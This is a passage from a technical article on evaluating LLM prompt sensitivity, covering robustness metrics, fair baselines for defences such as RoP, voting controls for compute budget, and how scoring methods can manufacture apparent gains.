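|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60, 68, 74, 78, 80 | 72 | 20 | 7.3 |
| Defended prompt | 57, 58, 58, 58, 59 | 58 | 2 | 0.6 |

Accuracy ranges from 60 to 80 across formats with the plain prompt and from 57 to 59 with the defended prompt. The defended prompt has a tenth of the spread because all its formats do about equally poorly, and even its best is worse than the plain prompt's worst. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends reporting the spread next to accuracy when developers can't tightly control the prompt format.

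Another option is to combine level and variation in one score. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, propose this one:

combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

In the example, the plain prompt gets 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.74 and the defended prompt gets 0.59 × 0.99 = 0.58, so the score doesn't reward uniformly poor results. But it depends heavily on the best format, which a developer can find only by testing formats on questions with known answers.

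The spread also depends on how many formats the researchers tried, because an extra format can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues used ten random formats per task in their main analysis and describe the resulting spreads as lower bounds. The standard deviation does not tend to keep growing as formats are added, so it is easier to compare between studies, but it can understate a rare failure. If nine formats score 80% and one scores 50%, the standard deviation is 9 points and the spread is 30.

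### Agreement between answers

A spread of zero does not mean that the answers are stable, because two wordings can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. If one wording gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second, both have an accuracy of 50%. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites a similar objection by Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), who argue that the variance of accuracy does not capture how the responses are distributed.

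Measures of answer consistency compare the answers to each question directly. The simplest is the share of prompt pairs that produce the same answer, as in the table at the start of this section. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes the Prompt Stability Score, which adapts the methods social scientists use to check whether several people label the same texts in the same way, replacing the people with reworded prompts.

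Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification tasks. They have a language model reword the task description, run each question under 30 versions, and calculate *p̄*(*y*), the average probability of each answer *y*. With their settings, this is roughly the share of versions that produce that answer. *Sensitivity* is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are distributed, divided by its maximum:

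sensitivity = −[*p̄*(*y*₁) ln *p̄*(*y*₁) + … + *p̄*(*y*ₖ) ln *p̄*(*y*ₖ)] / ln *k*

Here *k* is the number of possible answers. Sensitivity is 0 if all versions agree and 1 if the answers are evenly divided, and it rises steeply in between. It isn't the share of answers that change, since with two possible answers, three dissenting versions out of 30 give a sensitivity of 0.47.

What Errica and colleagues call *consistency* is not agreement between answers to the same question. It compares two different questions, *x* and *x*′, that belong to the same class:

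consistency = 1 − ½ × [|*p̄*(*y*₁ | *x*) − *p̄*(*y*₁ | *x*′)| + … + |*p̄*(*y*ₖ | *x*) − *p̄*(*y*ₖ | *x*′)|]

For example, suppose the correct label for two questions is "person". If 90% of the versions of the prompt label one question correctly and 40% label the other correctly, with "entity" as the only alternative, the consistency is 0.5. High consistency suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout the class, which a better prompt might fix. Low consistency means the mistakes differ from question to question, and the cause may be the model rather than the prompt.

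Developers can calculate sensitivity without knowing the correct answers, so they can use it on unlabelled questions. Errica and colleagues sorted one dataset's questions by sensitivity and found that the ten most sensitive all concerned dates. They added a sentence to the prompt explaining that such questions belong to the class "number". Over 30 versions of the prompt, the number of correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

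Low sensitivity does not prove that a model's answers are correct. A model that always gives the same label has the best possible sensitivity (0) and consistency (1), however often it is wrong. Errica and colleagues report a less extreme case for Mixtral, an open model, on a task with three possible labels. Adding one solved example per label lowered sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.017, but it also lowered the F1 score (a measure of correctness similar to accuracy) from 0.672 to 0.652. Detailed descriptions of the labels lowered sensitivity to 0.013 and raised F1 to 0.788. The two prompts have similar sensitivity, but only the one with detailed descriptions is a clear improvement.

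All of these measures use only the model's outputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, consider this too coarse. They estimate how combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs", jointly affect the score of the correct answer. Many of these effects changed sharply between equivalent templates even when the final answer stayed the same. These changes might help explain why a model fails on the next question, but users would not notice them. A defence that only made these effects steadier would not improve any answers.

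### The worst prompt or the average

Worst-prompt accuracy can mean two things. The first is the lowest accuracy that any single prompt gets over the whole dataset. The second is the average, over all questions, of the worst result on each question. The worst prompt can differ from question to question, so the second figure is never higher than the first. If two prompts each get a different one of two questions right, worst-prompt accuracy is 50% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

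*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the question-by-question method in its benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval. The benchmark consists of ordinary user requests, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked and revised. A judge model estimates the probability that each response is better than a reference model's. For each request, Cao and colleagues take the score for the original wording, the worst, best and average scores over all eleven wordings, and the standard deviation, then average each of these over the requests.

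To decide how many paraphrases they needed, they recalculated the scores of Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, for every possible selection of wordings:

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Best score | 29.2 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |

The model and the requests are the same in every column, and the worst score falls because each extra wording is another chance to fail. If a model can answer a question under 90% of all possible wordings, the probability that it succeeds with all *n* random wordings is 0.9ⁿ, or 59% for five and 31% for eleven. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases sufficient because the scores level off, although the last wording still lowered the worst score by about half a point.

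A worst-case score therefore means little without the number of prompts tested. If researchers tested a plain prompt with eleven wordings and a defended one with three, the defence could appear to raise the worst score from 9.4 to 17.5 even if it had no effect. Both need the same number of wordings, preferably the same ones.

The main argument for measuring the worst case is that a user sends only one of the eleven prompts, and if it works badly, good results with the other ten don't help. Cao and colleagues add that ordinary users can't be expected to master prompt-writing and usually have no set of solved questions on which to compare wordings. Asking a model to choose the wording helps little. When the researchers showed ChatGPT the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to the better response, it chose correctly 51% of the time.

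Nobody knows in advance which wording a user will send, so the average score is the best forecast of the result if the test uses each wording about as often as users do. The worst score describes a service in which every user happens to choose the worst of eleven wordings for their request. It also gives a single odd paraphrase as much influence as the other ten together. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for measuring robustness to paraphrases because such outliers affect it less, but they think the measure should depend on the purpose. A developer who will put one fixed instruction into a product can look for the best one, as long as they confirm its score on new questions.

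The average seems the better default for ordinary users, whose wordings vary by accident. The worst case deserves more weight when a bad answer does much more harm than a good answer does good. It is also the natural measure when an attacker chooses the wording, though testers then usually report the attack success rate.

Whether a defence beats the baseline can depend on whether we compare worst or average scores. When Cao and colleagues had Llama-2-13B-chat combine its predictions for all eleven wordings into one response, the worst score rose from 4.8 to 17.3, but the average fell from 24.0 to 17.3. The two final scores are equal because the method produces only one response per request. In real use, a program would have to write the paraphrases itself, starting from the user's wording. Different wordings could lead to different paraphrases and responses, so the real worst score would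 probably be lower than 17.3.

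## What counts as a fair baseline

A defence deserves credit for a gain only if nothing else in the comparison could have produced it. The baseline therefore has to match the defended prompt in five respects:

1. Model: the same model does all the work in both arms, including any rewriting before the final answer.
2. Budget: both arms may use the same number of calls or tokens.
3. Examples: both prompts contain the same number of solved examples, or neither contains any.
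4. Tuning effort: the researchers try as hard to find a good baseline prompt as a good defended one.
5. Knowledge of the perturbation: if one prompt mentions typos because the test questions contain typos, so does the other.

Sometimes the defence is itself one of these differences. Zheng and Saparov put errors in the solved examples, so they needed a second baseline prompt with the same number of error-free examples to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of including examples at all.

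RoP is a good test case because Mu and colleagues published its prompts, its token costs and the results of its separate stages.

### RoP's lead over four baselines

In the main experiment, GPT-4o altered the questions of six arithmetic datasets in five ways, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered them. Besides the plain prompt, there were three other baselines: a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) and PromptAgent, a system that refines a prompt over several rounds. These are the average accuracies over the six datasets, in percent:

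| Perturbation | Plain | Chain of thought | APE | PromptAgent | RoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 77.5 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| Reordered words | 78.4 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| Homophones | 72.2 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant statements | 58.9 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 52.0 | 74.0 |

Across the five perturbations, RoP beats the plain prompt by 4.7, 6.3, 1.8, 9.5 and 15.1 points, but it beats chain of thought by only 2.0, 1.5, 0.3, 2.7 and 15.6. Chain of thought, which has no repair step, therefore achieves between 57% and 83% of RoP's gain on the first four perturbations. On the fifth, irrelevant statements, it scores 0.5 points below the plain prompt. Chain of thought also scores higher than RoP in seven of the 30 combinations of dataset and perturbation.

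Mu and colleagues state that RoP improves accuracy by an average of 16.1% over the baselines when the questions contain irrelevant statements. This is the difference, in percentage points, between RoP's 74.0% and the four baselines' mean of 57.9%. That mean includes PromptAgent, which does worse than the plain prompt. RoP's lead over the best baseline, APE, is 11.6 points, which is still a large gain and by far the strongest result in the table. Choosing the best baseline after seeing the results slightly favours the baselines, because the highest score may be partly due to luck.

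Even without RoP's accuracy on clean questions, the MultiArith results show that correcting misspellings doesn't explain all of its gain. RoP got 95.0% of the misspelled questions right, while the plain prompt got 87.0% of them and 90.5% of the clean ones. Perfect correction would therefore raise the plain prompt's score to about 90.5%, which accounts for 3.5 of RoP's 8 percentage points. The other 4.5 must come from RoP's second stage or from chance.

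### What each stage contributes

Mu and colleagues also ran each stage of RoP without the other, on five of the six datasets. Such a test is called an ablation. The correction-only version repairs the question but adds no guidance instruction. The guidance-only version, which is essentially APE, works on the damaged question. Averaged over the five datasets, the accuracies in percent are:

| Perturbation | Plain | Correction only | Guidance only | RoP |
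|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 78.0 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 82.9 |
| Look-alike characters | 76.4 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 83.1 |
| Reordered words | 78.8 | 73.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Homophones | 73.5 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Irrelevant statements | 59.9 | 70.8 | 61.8 | 73.8 |

Correction accounts for 10.9 of the 13.9 points gained on questions with irrelevant statements. This fits the idea that RoP removes the distraction and the model then solves an ordinary problem. But on misspelled MultiArith questions, correction alone raised accuracy only from 87.0% to 89.0%, and adding the guidance stage raised it another 6 points.

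AddSub, a dataset of addition and subtraction problems, distorts two of the averages. Correction alone lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 60.3% with reordered words and from 82.0% to 62.3% with homophones. Without AddSub, correction alone raises average accuracy by 0.6 points on reordered words and 6.2 on homophones. The full method scored above 84% on AddSub in both cases, presumably with the same corrected questions, so the corrections probably did not ruin the questions. The drop may come from how GPT-3.5-Turbo answered without the guidance instruction.

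The guidance-only average for character errors is also doubtful, because it includes 97.2% on MultiArith, whereas the main results list 91.2% for APE on the same dataset. With the lower figure, the average would be 76.7%, which is below the plain prompt's average.

### Which model does the work

GPT-4o wrote RoP's instructions and may also have corrected the questions, although the description of the experiment does not list correction among the model's tasks. The plain prompt was used without help from GPT-4o.

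A second experiment replaced GPT-4o with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the "optimizer", the model that writes the instructions. It used two arithmetic datasets, AQUA and GSM8K, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. These are the average accuracies for four of the perturbations, in percent:

| Perturbation | Plain | RoP, GPT-3.5-Turbo as optimizer | RoP, GPT-4o as optimizer |
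|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 63.7 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Reordered words | 67.3 | 68.0 | 69.9 |
| Homophones | 61.8 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Irrelevant statements | 61.2 | 62.0 | 64.9 |

Without GPT-4o, RoP keeps about 70% of its gain on homophones, but only about 20% on irrelevant statements. RoP can therefore work without a stronger model, though much of its advantage in the main experiment may depend on one.

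On CommonsenseQA with irrelevant statements, the plain prompt scored 74.8%, compared with 70.8% for RoP with GPT-4o as optimizer and 69.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The plain prompt's score on clean questions works out at about 77.5%, so the irrelevant statements lowered it by less than 3 points. The correction step had little to repair, and it may have removed details that the model needed.

Mu and colleagues compared RoP with the spell-checker on SingleEq, MultiArith and CommonsenseQA. With look-alike characters, average accuracy was 81.4% for the plain prompt, 85.1% with the spell-checker and 87.4% with RoP, so the spell-checker achieved over 60% of RoP's gain. With character errors, accuracy was 77.7%, 80.0% and 87.2% respectively, and the spell-checker achieved only about a quarter of RoP's gain. On misspelled SingleEq questions, the spell-checker lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%. Language-model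 repair therefore seems worth having for character errors, but a developer who expects only look-alike characters could get much of the benefit from a spell-checker.

When researchers average over several models, they also have to use the same models for every technique. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. The plain prompt averaged 60.8% accuracy over all its runs, but these included 15 model configurations on which no other technique was run. On the non-reasoning configurations that ran all eight techniques, it averaged 48.3%. Comparing raw averages would have given the plain prompt an advantage of more than 12 points unrelated to prompting.

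### Examples, tuning effort and knowledge of the errors

The solved examples in RoP's second stage would give it the advantage of ordinary few-shot prompting, but the token counts for AQUA suggest that the final prompt contained none. On questions with reordered words, the plain prompt averages 88 tokens and RoP's final prompt 112. The guidance instruction accounts for roughly those 24 extra tokens, which leaves no room for solved examples. The chain-of-thought prompt, which does contain examples, averages 623 tokens.

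Either the runs in the accounting had no examples in the final prompt, or the accounting omits them. If the prompt had no examples, the solved examples cannot explain the second stage's contribution, and a generic instruction to solve the problem and choose an option did surprisingly well. A plain prompt with the same instruction would settle the question. Guidance-only comes close to this control, but APE wrote its instruction separately, in different wording.

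The wording matters because some of the automatically written baseline prompts are so poor that anyone reading them would have rejected them. For AQUA questions with look-alike characters, APE's prompt is an instruction to "create math word problems and provide multiple choice answers" instead of solving the given problem. It scored 52.8%, and RoP scored 70.1%. For homophones, PromptAgent's prompt is an instruction to select the largest integer among the options that satisfies the condition, which suits only certain problems.

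Extensive tuning does not guarantee a strong baseline. PromptAgent used about 2 million tokens to prepare its prompt for misspelled AQUA questions, compared with about 177,000 for RoP's instructions, but its accuracy was 56.3%, below the plain prompt's 57.9%. Researchers should also check that the tuned prompt makes sense and beats the untuned one on questions not used for tuning.

RoP also relies on knowing the type of perturbation in advance. Two of APE's prompts happen to show how much a simple warning helps. For misspelled AQUA questions, APE's prompt describes the text as scrambled or misspelled, and accuracy was 57.9%, the same as with the plain prompt. For homophones, it mentions deliberate spelling errors, and accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 56.3% for the plain prompt and 64.6% for RoP. Warning the model about the errors therefore accounts for less than half of RoP's gain in these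 two cases.

RoP's repair is chosen to match the known type of perturbation, which could affect the results more than a warning about possible errors would. A fair test would use one general correction instruction for all five perturbations and for clean questions. The published results include no such test.

### Voting as a control for budget

The usual control for extra computation is *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer is kept. A defence that uses five calls is therefore compared with a vote over five answers to an undefended prompt. For the template ensembles of Seleznyov and colleagues, which combine one answer from each of five formats, the baseline is a vote over five answers to a single format.

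*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) proposed including the budget in comparisons of reasoning methods, and found chain of thought with voting very competitive. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with more questions per dataset and added statistical tests. The study tested seven methods, including self-criticism and debates between copies of a model, on two mathematics benchmarks with three small open models.

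The procedure was as follows:

1. The model writes 16 independent chain-of-thought answers to each question.
2. A program repeatedly draws subsets of these answers, takes a vote in each, and records its accuracy and the number of tokens that the answers used.
3. The results form a curve of accuracy against cost, and each method competes with the point on the curve at its own measured cost.

The smallest model's results on GSM8K show why the control matters. A single chain of thought got 72.0% of the questions right, and a debate between three copies got 74.0%. But the debate used 2,539 tokens per question instead of 292, and a vote using as many tokens as the debate reached 79.2%. Over all 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting with equal token use, and ten were reliably worse. Only two of those ten were still reliably worse after a stricter correction for the number of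 comparisons.

Studies of multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model divide the work or discuss it, have found much the same. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team of agents only tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times the compute. *PACE* (2026) summarises several similar audits, including one of 23 models by Ferreira and colleagues, in which debate often tied with or lost to majority voting when both had the same budget.

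These experiments show that a gain over a single answer is weak evidence in favour of any method that uses several calls. They used ordinary reasoning questions, so they do not show that defences against perturbation would also lose to a vote.

The winner can also change with the size of the budget. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, tested eight prompting strategies on six models and six benchmarks. Some complicated prompts did best with few samples, but simple chain of thought overtook them as the number of samples grew. Suppose that a question has three possible answers, the first of which is correct. In an example from the paper, one prompt produces them with probabilities of 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01, and chain of thought with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The probability that the vote is right is then:

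| Answers in the vote | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated prompt | 64.0% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| Chain of thought | 60.0% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

Chain of thought is less accurate when only one answer is sampled, but its errors are split between two wrong answers, so neither is likely to win a vote over several samples. A defence should therefore be compared with the baseline at several sampling budgets.

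### When voting is a weak control

Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and one wrong answer with probability 0.5, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems in its tests. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that voting brought little or no improvement for two small reasoning models on competition mathematics.

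Perturbations could cause this sort of consistent error, because every sample contains the same typo or irrelevant sentence. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested whether models can check the steps of a mathematical solution. On perturbed inputs, voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.3% to 32.0%, and the paper attributes such drops to a wrong rule that the model applies consistently.

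If these scores are simple accuracies, consistent errors cannot be the whole explanation. An answer that the model gives more than half the time wins a large vote, so the vote can only lose questions that the model gets right half the time or less. With an average of 76.3%, at most 47% of the questions could be that hard, even if the model always got the others right. The vote should therefore get at least 53% right. The two conditions probably differed in something besides the number of answers, perhaps the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Mirzaei tested temperature separately, and a single answer at temperature zero scored between 1.5 points lower and 5.7 points higher than one at the temperature used for voting.

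A vote over several answers can do worse than a single answer, so a defence should beat both, not just the weaker one.

RoP poses another problem, because it makes only two calls. Suppose that a plain prompt is right with probability *p* and the program chooses at random when two answers disagree. The probability of a correct result is

*p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

so a vote between two answers is exactly as accurate as one answer. A better control would use the first call to restate the question, with no mention of errors, and the second to answer it under RoP's guidance instruction. Any remaining lead would then come from the correction instruction.

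### Counting the cost

Mu and colleagues report that RoP uses 1.74 to 3.00 times as many tokens per question as the plain prompt. This includes the tokens that GPT-4o used to write the instructions, divided among only 254 AQUA questions. A developer pays this cost once, so with many thousands of questions it almost disappears. The average tokens per question were:

| Perturbation | Plain | Chain of thought | RoP with instruction writing | RoP without it |
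|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 628 | 1,104 | 1,493 | 795 |
| Look-alike characters | 603 | 1,105 | 1,440 | 760 |
| Reordered words | 579 | 1,057 | 1,378 | 733 |
| Homophones | 588 | 1,105 | 1,760 | 1,136 |
| Irrelevant statements | 848 | 1,087 | 1,474 | 806 |

Excluding the tokens used to write the instructions, RoP uses 0.95 to 1.93 times as many tokens as the plain prompt, and fewer than chain of thought in four of the five cases. It uses fewer than the plain prompt on questions with irrelevant statements, where the plain prompt leads to longer answers. Extra tokens are therefore a poor explanation for RoP's gain, at least in that case. The help from GPT-4o is a more serious unfairness in the comparison, and token counts do not capture it because they treat a stronger model's tokens like any others.

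The unit used to measure each method's resource use can change the result of a comparison. Mirzaei counted only the tokens the models wrote. One of the methods had a model choose the best of eight answers, which meant reading all eight again. When the count included the text the model read, this method's deficit against voting on GSM8K grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the smallest model. Measuring elapsed time can also change the comparison, because a program can collect the answers for a vote in parallel, whereas RoP must correct a question before answering it.

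Models that reason before answering are particularly hard to match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token* (2026) considers the token counts reported by the service unreliable, so it gives both systems the same requested limit on reasoning. At a limit of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% as a single agent and 46.2% as a sequence of agents, but the sequence also wrote 527 words of visible text per question, compared with 138 for the single agent. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 55.1% and the sequence 50.7%. The sequence's lead at 100 tokens could easily come from reasoning in its visible text, which the limit does not cover.

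### The whole package

For a developer choosing a prompt for a product, an unequal comparison is the right one, provided that the costs appear next to the scores. The developer will use the correction step, the second call and GPT-4o's instructions together, so it doesn't matter to them which part works. On AQUA, RoP was the most accurate of the five methods under every perturbation, and it usually had lower running costs than chain of thought.

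The objection does not apply to knowledge of the perturbation, because a developer who adopts the package does not get that knowledge with it. In a product, something would have to identify the kind of damage first, or one instruction would have to handle every kind. Most questions might also need no correction, and without RoP's accuracy on clean questions, a developer cannot tell whether it would help or harm users who make no mistakes.

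## When the scoring method creates the gain

Two prompts can get different scores for the same answers if the scoring program parses one prompt's outputs more reliably than the other's. Defences often change how a model phrases its answer, as do some perturbations, and the resulting change in score can look like a change in robustness.

### Four ways to score an answer

*Exact match* compares the whole output with the reference answer, usually after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. *Pattern extraction* searches the output for something that looks like a final answer, such as the last number. A *judge* is a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the output, and decides whether the output matches. Here is how these scorers would treat four correct answers to the apple problem, assuming that the judge works properly:

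| Output | Exact match | Last number | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| The answer is 3. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Three | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 3 of the 12 green apples are bruised. | Wrong | Wrong (it reads 12) | Right |

*Probability ranking* picks the permitted answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and ignores the answer the model writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this suited older models such as the original GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their text was hard to interpret. Ranking always returns a permitted answer, so it never fails visibly, but that answer may differ from the one the model would have written.

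### A format fix that looks like robustness

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right with or without typos, under both a plain prompt and a defended one, so the defence has nothing to repair. The scorer takes the last number in the output as the answer. With the plain prompt, the model sometimes adds a remark containing another number after its answer, more often when it comments on a typo. The scorer therefore misreads 5% of the right answers to clean questions and 20% of the right answers to perturbed ones. The defence adds the sentence "End with 'The answer is' and a number", which prevents all the misreadings.

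| | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, true accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Plain prompt, measured accuracy | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Defended prompt, true and measured accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The defence appears to remove a 12-point loss, but it has not changed whether any answer is right. The difference of differences is also 12 points, so it doesn't reveal the problem. It would be zero if the scorer misread the same share of right answers to clean questions as to perturbed ones.

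If the finished product uses a program to read the answers, the gain is real for its users, since an answer the program can't read is useless to them. But the test should then use that same program, and the baseline prompt should include the same sentence about how to end the answer.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that a scoring error made few-shot chain of thought appear to beat zero-shot chain of thought on GSM8K. Two common evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in the output as the answer. The paper's prompts told the model to put its answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and the frameworks' scripts often misread boxed answers. The few-shot examples taught the model to end with "So the answer is", which the scripts read more reliably. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number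 in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored highest.

That comparison instead favoured zero-shot prompting, because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. When they then used the corrected script for all prompts, solved examples still brought little or no gain for recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series. Some older or weaker models, including Llama-2-7B, did gain from them, so the examples helped those models with the mathematics too.

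Cheng and colleagues tested what the examples contributed by replacing the questions and worked answers in them with "xxx" but keeping the phrase "So the answer is". Part of the benefit remained. When they replaced the phrase as well, accuracy fell back to the level without examples. Kojima and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that examples from CommonsenseQA helped considerably on AQUA, which is also multiple-choice, but much less on MultiArith, where the answers are numbers. If a defence adds solved examples, some of its lead may therefore come from the answer format they demonstrate.

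### Probability ranking against a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether models are as sensitive to prompt wording as earlier studies had reported, or whether the scorers caused much of the variation. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored four open models by probability ranking and all seven models with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

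The difference was largest for Gemma-2, a small open model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under probability ranking, its accuracy ran from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but a standard deviation of 0.5 over 12 templates allows a range of at most about 2.5.)

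Random guessing achieves 25% accuracy on questions with four options, and the templates suggest how a capable model could score so low. Five of the 12 ask for a phrase or sentence, such as one beginning "I have chosen option", so a model that follows the instruction will start with "I" or another word rather than an option letter. Suppose the probability of "I" is 0.98, "A" is 0.00003 and "B" is 0.00001. Ranking selects A, even if the model would have written "I have chosen option B". Hua and colleagues do not trace individual failures, but this probably explains many of them.

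In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of failure directly. Their prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many out of 100 readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 63 of 64 items, the most probable first token of Qwen3-4B's reply was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. The median combined probability of the five permitted numbers was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the scorer turned them into a forecast anyway.

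Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at identifying the questions a reader had answered correctly, with an average AUC of 0.49. The AUC is the probability that a correctly answered question gets a higher forecast than a wrongly answered one, so 0.5 is chance. When Guo and colleagues began each model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median combined probability of the five numbers rose above 0.99 for each model, and the average AUC rose to 0.62. A defence that supplies the start of a reply, or asks for a bare letter, could raise a ranking score in the same way.

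A low combined probability is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the score is useless. In another of their tests, a scorer used the probability of "True" to estimate whether a model's answer was correct. Together, "True" and "False" received almost no probability, but comparing their probabilities still gave an AUC of 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

The scorer also affected which models came out ahead. Hua and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that every template gives the same order. In this table, each row compares the two scorers on the same models:

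| Benchmark | Usual scorer | Correlation, usual scorer | Correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Probability ranking | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Probability ranking | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Probability ranking | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Pattern extraction with algebra | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the usual scorer gives partial credit for words shared with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the reference is "50 years". The MATH scorer checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, and its results were as stable as the judge's. A rule-based scorer can therefore work well if it accepts the different ways of writing a correct answer.

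### Stable averages with unstable answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their human check supports this for average accuracy but not for individual answers. Three people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result under every template, whether right or wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did.

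For 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random word choice cannot explain these differences, which can cancel out in the average. The 0.50 correlation on GPQA Diamond also shows that the ranking of the four open models depended on the template even when a judge scored the answers.

A better scorer therefore removes some, but not all, of the apparent need for a defence. When the judge scores ARC-Challenge, a defence could hardly make Gemma-2's average steadier, but on GPQA Diamond it could still make individual answers more consistent.

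### Why two studies disagree about ranking

Seleznyov and colleagues found that probability ranking was more stable than scoring the generated text, which seems to contradict Hua and colleagues. They compared ranking with exact match for eight open models on 52 tasks. These are four of the results. Each deviation is two standard deviations over prompt formats:

| Model | Average accuracy, exact match | Deviation, exact match | Average accuracy, ranking | Deviation, ranking |
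|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 32 points | 66% | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 11 points | 63% | 6 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46% | 11 points | 46% | 9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 14 points | 67% | 4 points |

Ranking had the smaller deviation for all eight models. But the studies scored written answers differently. Exact match would reject "The answer is B" if the reference is "B", while a judge would accept it. So some of the instability that Seleznyov and colleagues found in generated text may come from correct answers being marked wrong because of their form.

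Their prompts also suited ranking better. Each contained two solved examples in the test question's format, which showed the model that a bare answer comes next, so ranking compared the options at the point where the model was about to write one. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts had no solved examples, and several asked for other words before the answer.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Ranking can be stable when the prompt leads straight to one of the options, and so can text scoring when the scorer accepts any clear statement of the answer. If Seleznyov and colleagues' outputs are still available, running a judge on them would show how much of Gemma's variation was due to format.

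Their advice to prefer ranking is reasonable for a product that chooses between fixed labels and has access to the probabilities. It is less relevant to a chatbot, whose users see only the text. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that scores based on the first token often misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and that these scores are more sensitive to the prompt's format.

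### Losses that a lenient scorer does not remove

Scoring cannot explain every reported loss. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks without giving them solved examples. They had a language model either replace words in each item with synonyms or rearrange its sentences. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing words lowered average accuracy by 7.7 points, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. The loss from replacing words was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models.

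On SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, Kostić and colleagues applied three scorers to the same outputs. Averaging their results for replaced words over the 23 models gives:

| Scorer | Original score | Loss in points | Increase in the gap below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 73.4 | 4.2 | 16% |
| Word overlap | 85.8 | 3.4 | 24% |
| Similarity of meaning | 91.8 | 1.8 | 22% |

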